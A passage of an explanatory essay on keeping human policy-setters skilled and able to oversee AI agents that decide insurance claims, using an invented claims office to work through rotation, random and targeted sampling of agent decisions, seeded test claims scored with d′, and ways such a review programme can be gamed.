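Rotation usually relies on other people still doing the job. A justice on circuit sat beside a district judge who knew the local courts. A policy-setter who goes back to claims in an office run by AI agents may find nobody there to tell her she has misread a photograph. The 40 supervised hours that a lapsed reactor operator must complete also require a practicing supervisor. If all six policy-setters lapse at the same time, none of them can supervise the others' return.

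The office could instead rotate the six, with each spending two months a year on claims. One of them would always be in practice and could teach the next. Each would decide about 1,800 claims a year, compared with 1,344 under the 56-hour minimum, but would then spend ten months away from casework. If the skill faded by 10 per cent a month, about 35 per cent of what the casework had added would remain after ten months, compared with about 73 per cent after a three-month gap.

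Short, frequent practice is therefore probably better for veterans, whose main problem is that their case knowledge decays, and it also exposes them regularly to new kinds of claim. The successor instead needs a long period of casework at the start. If the office waits until its last veteran has left, she can still do the casework, but no veteran will be there to teach her.

Practice casework may also harm claimants. If the agents decide most claims faster and more consistently than a policy-setter who is out of practice, the people whose claims she decides get slower and perhaps worse service. A second check on her decisions would reduce the harm, but she might then take less care.

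Two proposals from 2026 would reserve some work for people, but neither has been tested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who oversee AI agents should regularly do the underlying task themselves, rotating between working with and without AI. They would use planted errors to decide when someone needs a break, a move or retraining. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) set out a broader framework for dividing work between people and AI, in which an AI agent can also delegate tasks to a person. They argue that the division should depend on what AI should do as well as what it can do. They add that where mistakes would be serious, using a person may be cheaper than using an AI agent because of the cost of monitoring the agent.

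If the claims office reserved work for the six on that last ground alone, they would decide only its largest and riskiest claims. They would get useful practice, but they might lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, and the kitchen floor claim would probably never reach them. The office would have to give them a share of ordinary claims for practice, even though an agent could decide each one more cheaply. Managers could save money by cutting that share in any year when the policy seemed to be working.

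Exercises might be easier to defend. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can preserve a skill without keeping all the work that once taught it, and that medical students have learned some specific skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. But exercises may not include the full range of routine cases, and a set of old claims would contain no retouched photographs. If the six practised on this month's claims after the agents had decided them, they would see what claimants are sending now without delaying anyone's payment.

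## A worked programme of parallel decisions

Practice on claims the agents have already decided could also test the agents, the policy and the policy-setters. Suppose a program draws 300 claims at random each month from the office's 200,000 and gives 50 to each of the six policy-setters. Each decides her 50 without seeing the agents' answers, then compares. At 12 minutes a claim, this takes her 10 hours a month. A full-time handler takes 10 minutes a claim, but the policy-setter also has to write down her reasons. These figures are invented, like all the others for the claims office.

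On her form, the policy-setter should state both what the policy requires and what she thinks the office ought to do. If she gave only the first answer, the programme would not reveal rules that are clear but wrong. For example, if the policy clearly excludes a claim that the office should pay, she and the agents would both refuse it by applying the policy correctly, and the office would record an agreement.

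### What 300 claims can teach

If a type of claim makes up a share *f* of all claims, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* random claims is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 1-in-100 type and 300 claims, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Type of claim | One policy-setter, one month (50 claims) | All six, one month (300) | All six, one year (3,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | Over 99% |
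| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 30% |

The sample therefore keeps the six policy-setters familiar with ordinary claims but not with rare ones. In most months, a policy-setter will not see a claim of even a 1-in-100 type, so she depends on her colleagues to tell her about it. The 40 water-damage claims that go wrong each month are one in 5,000 of all claims, so the six together would see one about every 17 months.

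Mistakes are hard to find by random sampling, even when they are fairly common. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example where 13 per cent of a set of postings have some feature and a language model misses 55 per cent of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. The paper recommends sampling both the items the model flagged and those it didn't, and focusing the search of unflagged items where misses are likely.

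Government agencies already mix random and targeted samples. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes how several agencies check their decisions. The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council picks some decisions at random and others by their issues and facts. Random samples give a fair picture of the whole, but reviewers who use only random samples spend much of their time on kinds of case that rarely go wrong.

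The six could each add 20 targeted claims a month, 120 in total, drawn from appeals, claims that the agents refer to a person, and claims on which two runs of the agents give different answers. All three sources are biased. Appeals, like complaints, rarely reveal wrongful payments, and Ho and colleagues cite a study that found errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in cases overall.

Repeated runs expose mistakes that the agents make only some of the time. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 twice chose records for a literature review under the same instructions. The two runs differed on 94 of 1,131 records, or 8.3 per cent. The first run missed 55 of the 316 records that belonged in the review, and the second kept 15 of those. Comparing the runs would therefore have exposed those 15 mistakes but not the 40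 that both runs made. At the same rate, two runs over 200,000 claims would differ on 16,600 of them, and the office would have to sample from those too.

The supply of targeted claims can also change when the claims themselves haven't. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, found that how an organisation configures a model can affect which outputs reach a human reviewer. If the six see more disputed leaks after the office changes a setting, they shouldn't assume that customers' pipes have got worse.

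For these reasons the office must record the targeted claims separately, but it should mix them with the random ones when giving them to each policy-setter, so that she doesn't read them with more suspicion. Suppose the six disagree with the agents on 24 of the 300 random claims and 48 of the 120 targeted ones. The random claims suggest a disagreement rate of 8 per cent, or 16,000 claims a month. Combining the two samples would give 72 out of 420, or 17 per cent, and wrongly raise the monthly estimate to 34,000. Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling if they know each claim's chance of selection. But *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that when a model's uncertainty scores are poor, choosing cases by those scores can give noisier estimates than choosing at random.

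### Sorting the disagreements

With 24 disagreements in 300 random claims, the 95 per cent interval for the true disagreement rate runs from about 5 to 12 per cent, or about 11,000 to 23,000 claims a month. A year of monthly samples with the same disagreement rate would narrow it to about 7 to 9 per cent. One month's sample can show roughly how common disagreement is, but not whether it has risen since the month before.

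An 8 per cent rate does not mean that the agents are wrong 8 per cent of the time, because people disagree with one another and a model may disagree with itself. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared lists of the legal issues in court judgments, using a score that reaches 100 per cent when two lists match. Two human experts scored 88.1 per cent against each other, and a language model scored between 72.7 and 83.6 per cent against them. Two runs of the model scored 78.3 per cent against each other, so a good part of its disagreement with the experts came from its own inconsistency.

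The office can obtain similar baselines with little extra work. Each policy-setter could decide five of her colleagues' randomly chosen claims as well as her own, and the agents could decide the disputed claims several more times. If the six policy-setters also disagreed with one another on 8 per cent of claims, their disagreement with the agents would be little evidence of a problem specific to the agents.

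The next step is to identify the cause of each disagreement. Ho and colleagues mention two Social Security judges in the same office, one of whom granted 89 per cent of claims and the other 19 per cent. They point out that such a gap may reflect legitimate discretion, one judge's mistake or an unclear rule. In the claims office, two policy-setters who had not decided the claim could assign the disagreement to one of these causes without knowing which answer came from their colleague and which from the agents.

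| Cause | How to recognise it | Claims | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error | The agent misread the file or broke a clear rule | 7 | Correct the claim, look for others like it, and report the fault to whoever runs the agents |
| Human error | The policy-setter misread the file or broke a clear rule | 9 | Tell her |
| Unclear rule | Both have the facts right, and the wording allows both answers | 6 | Redraft the rule |
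| Clear but wrong rule | The policy plainly requires the agents' answer, but the six think the result is wrong | 2 | Change the rule |

Only the last two causes call for a new rule. They account for eight of the 300 claims, which suggests about 5,300 a month, though the true number could easily be 3,000 or 10,000. In the other 16, somebody failed to follow a rule that was already correct, so rewriting the policy would make it longer without fixing the problem.

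The six will probably make more errors than the AI because they are out of practice, and even people in practice overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people and language models inferred facts about speakers from what they said. The people saw a model's answers only after giving their own, and an expert later settled the disagreements. Several times, the model had caught something the people had missed, such as the clue in "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Ho and colleagues write that experienced adjudicators develop mental shortcuts, some of which no longer comply with policy.

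Someone should also argue the agents' side. When the Appeals Council sends a case back, the Social Security judge who decided it can object, and if the two levels still disagree, a panel with two members from each decides. An agent won't object by itself, so the office could ask a different AI system to argue as strongly as it can for the agent's answer before the sorters choose a cause.

In some of the 276 agreements, the policy-setter and the agents will have made the same mistake, often because the file left something out. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food, has a partial remedy. Each year the states re-examine about 50,000 SNAP cases, and the federal Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-examines about half of those. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, reviewers interview the household and check its circumstances against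 other sources. The six could telephone ten claimants a month from the agreed cases.

### One disagreement followed to a new clause

Suppose the kitchen floor claim is one of the targeted claims, because the agents refused it on one run and paid it on another. The policy-setter pays it, but the agents' official answer was to refuse it. Since the wording allows both answers, the sorters record the rule as unclear.

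At their monthly meeting the six agree that the exclusion exists because people should deal with leaks they can see. They replace "pay for sudden water damage and refuse gradual water damage" with a longer clause:

> Refuse claims for water damage that built up over more than seven days if someone living in the home could reasonably have noticed it in that time. Pay for other water damage from a failed pipe or joint, unless the home had been empty for more than 30 days.

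The agents then decide 4,000 water-damage claims from a past month again, under both the old clause and the new one. If the agents were as inconsistent as GPT-5.4 was in the literature review, about 330 answers would differ between two runs of the old clause, which would hide the effect of the new wording. The office therefore runs each clause five times and looks only at claims where at least four runs gave one answer under the old clause and at least four gave the other answer under the new one.

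There are 28 such claims, and all move from refusal to payment. Twenty are for leaks in empty homes, which the six intended to be paid. The other eight are for leaks behind bath panels or under tiles in occupied homes, which nobody had considered at the meeting. The six decide these eight themselves and would pay five. In the other three, photographs show a brown stain on the ceiling below, but the agents had not treated it as something the owner could have noticed. The six add a sentence: "A stain, a damp smell or an unexplained rise in the water bill counts as something a person could have noticed."

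Redrafting from patterns of disagreement can work well on the cases that prompted it. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a language model revised the written guidelines for marking diseases in medical text after a comparison with experts' markings. The first revision cut the most pressing kind of miss from seven instances to one. But that count came from the same development texts that exposed the problem, so the six should test their second draft on a different month's claims. If 26 answers change there and the six agree with 25 of the changes, that is much better evidence than a perfect score on the first month.

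They can also test the wording itself. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a content-labelling model, describes giving an AI labelling system several phrasings of the same policy to find words that produced inconsistent labels. If the agents pay a claim when the clause reads "could reasonably have noticed" but refuse it when the clause reads "should have been aware of", the six haven't yet settled how careful an owner must be.

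Invented claims are useful for testing borderline cases under the clause. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that helps people refine a moderation policy by generating test comments and exploring examples similar to one the AI got wrong. The six might invent a claim from an owner who was away for 31 days, or from one whose neighbour came in every evening to feed the cat and never looked in the kitchen. They should keep these claims and run them again whenever anyone edits the water-damage rules, because a later edit could easily undo the current change.

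The new clause doesn't help people who were refused under the old one. If about 20 claims a month came from empty homes, a search of one year's claims would find about 240 of them. American states must reimburse households when a SNAP review finds an underpayment, and the office could likewise reopen the refusals that the six now think were wrong.

### Testing the policy-setters

The nine human errors might mean that the six are losing their skill, or that they had a hard month. *Seeded cases*, which have known right answers, help to separate these explanations. A forensic laboratory in Houston uses them in sections from toxicology to fingerprints. It first studied how each section received evidence, so that the test cases would look like real ones (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Secrecy matters because people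 who know they are being tested may work differently, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may therefore exaggerate accuracy.

Suppose each policy-setter's pile contains ten seeded claims a month. Five have a planted fault that should change the answer, such as a plumber's invoice dated before the leak began, and five are clean. Two retired handlers confirm the right answers beforehand. Finding a planted fault counts as a *hit*, and reporting a fault in a clean claim counts as a *false alarm*.

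Gan and Gan, whose model predicted that better checkers leave weaker reviewers, propose combining the two rates into one measure of skill, called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below zero, and 5 per cent of it lies below −1.645. Someone who finds 50 per cent of the faults and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the clean claims therefore has

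*d′* = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

A person who guesses has a *d′* of zero, however many claims she flags as faulty. A colleague who finds 70 per cent of the faults but wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound claims has a *d′* of about 1.37. Compared with a reviewer who finds fewer faults but has a higher *d′*, she is worse at telling faulty claims from sound ones, and she catches more faults only because she is readier to flag any claim.

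The measure needs a lot of claims. With 100 faulty and 100 clean claims, the standard error at this level of skill is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (100 × 0.399²) + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ (100 × 0.103²)) ≈ √(0.016 + 0.045) ≈ 0.25

The heights of the bell curve at the two points are 0.399 and 0.103. The curve is low at −1.645, so a small change in the false-alarm rate changes *z* a lot. The result therefore depends heavily on about five false alarms. If there had by chance been three, *d′* would be 1.88, and with eight it would be 1.41. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean claims, and Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 of them would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

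At ten seeded claims a month, one policy-setter would need 20 months to complete 200. A second test of the same size would show a statistically significant loss only if her *d′* had fallen by about 0.68, which means a fall from finding 50 per cent of the faults to finding 25 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. The six together would complete 200 in just over three months, so the office could track the team's average much sooner, but it might miss one person's decline.

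The share of faulty claims also affects the scores. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 per cent of those cells on average, and they missed fewer when such cells were common. A majority vote didn't help at 10 per cent, because most individual answers about the cancerous cells were wrong. A test in which half the claims are faulty would therefore make the six look more vigilant than they are at work, where faults are rare.

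But a set in which half the claims are faulty may be good for practice. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment in which people judged some images with feedback and others without. Of the images without feedback, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images were positive than when a fifth were. The office could use balanced sets for training and spread the seeded claims thinly for measurement.

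The seeded claims should include small faults, because a test with only obvious ones would overstate how well people catch errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos detected 55 per cent of planted errors that were four points out, but only 29 per cent of those that were two points out. They often didn't act on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of instances where the AI's rating was wrong and in 17 per cent where it was right. The office should therefore score the final decision as well as whether the person suspected a fault.

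Some of the seeded faults should be omissions from the file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, whether the draft stated something false or left something out. AI judges had particular trouble detecting omissions in clinical notes. If the claims agents have the same weakness, the people who check them need to be able to spot missing information. The agents should decide the seeded claims too because, as Gan and Gan point out, a fall in the machine's own *d′* can reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

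A high score proves only that someone can find the kinds of fault the office thought to plant. A policy-setter could spot every altered invoice and still see nothing wrong with the word "gradual". The office could give the successor from the data team the old water-damage clause and a few dozen old claims, and see whether she finds the problem the six found. Random, targeted and seeded claims, the five second decisions and a three-hour meeting would take each policy-setter 20 hours a month, about 13 per cent of her time. That is 60 hours a quarter, slightly more than the 56 that a practice minimum borrowed from reactor operators would require.

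### How the programme could fail

Suppose that after a year the disagreement rate has fallen from 8 per cent to 3. This could be because the policy is clearer and the agents are better, or because the six have started looking at the agents' answers before deciding. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled text, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers graded the model against labels influenced by its suggestions, its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

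The claims software should hide the agents' answer until the policy-setter has submitted hers, but she may still learn it from colleagues or from hints in the file. To check for this, the office can attach a deliberately wrong answer, presented as the agents', to a few test claims. If she gives the same wrong answer more often than colleagues who couldn't have seen it, she is probably copying.

Someone who rushes through her claims carelessly finishes 50 in two hours, repeats herself in her written reasons, and has a *d′* that drifts towards zero. She may disagree with the agents more often, because careless answers differ from careful ones, so the office can't detect carelessness from the disagreement rate alone. The cause may be her workload. Ho and colleagues note that pressure to produce decisions left Social Security's quality reviewers struggling to complete their reviews, and they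 advise agencies to protect time for reviews.

Rewarding agreement would do more damage, as SNAP shows. The federal government paid states bonuses for low error rates and fined them for high ones, although the states found most of the errors themselves. The USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states for its 2015 audit, *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*. In all eight, private consultants or state committees had found ways to explain away errors instead of reporting them. The official national error rate for 2013 was 3.2 per cent, the lowest in the programme's history, but the auditors concluded that the true rate was higher. The agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had examined few cases and ignored other reasons for the improvement.

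The stakes have since grown. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026) estimates that 43 states will face penalties at existing error rates, and that the penalties will exceed $100 million a year for two thirds of states. States pay no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending a household's benefits, so an official worried about penalties has reason to refuse.

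In the claims office, the same pressure would affect how disagreements are sorted. If managers' bonuses depended on agreement with the agents, more disagreements would be classed as "human error", where they would not count against anyone. The agreement rate would rise while *d′* and the rate of successful appeals stayed the same. The office could have outsiders re-sort a sample of the disagreements, and it should set no target for the agreement rate.

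The programme could also do everything else well without ever changing a rule. By the early 2000s, Social Security had learned that its reasons for sending cases back to judges stayed much the same from year to year. It later sorted errors into 156 types, found that some persisted because the policy was ambiguous, and issued clarifications. At the claims office's invented rate, eight random claims a month, or 96 a year, point to a faulty rule. The office should list each one with its date, the words in dispute and the clause that resolved it. If "gradual" appears in March, April and June with no resolving clause, the six are keeping up their casework, but claimants are still subject to the old policy.
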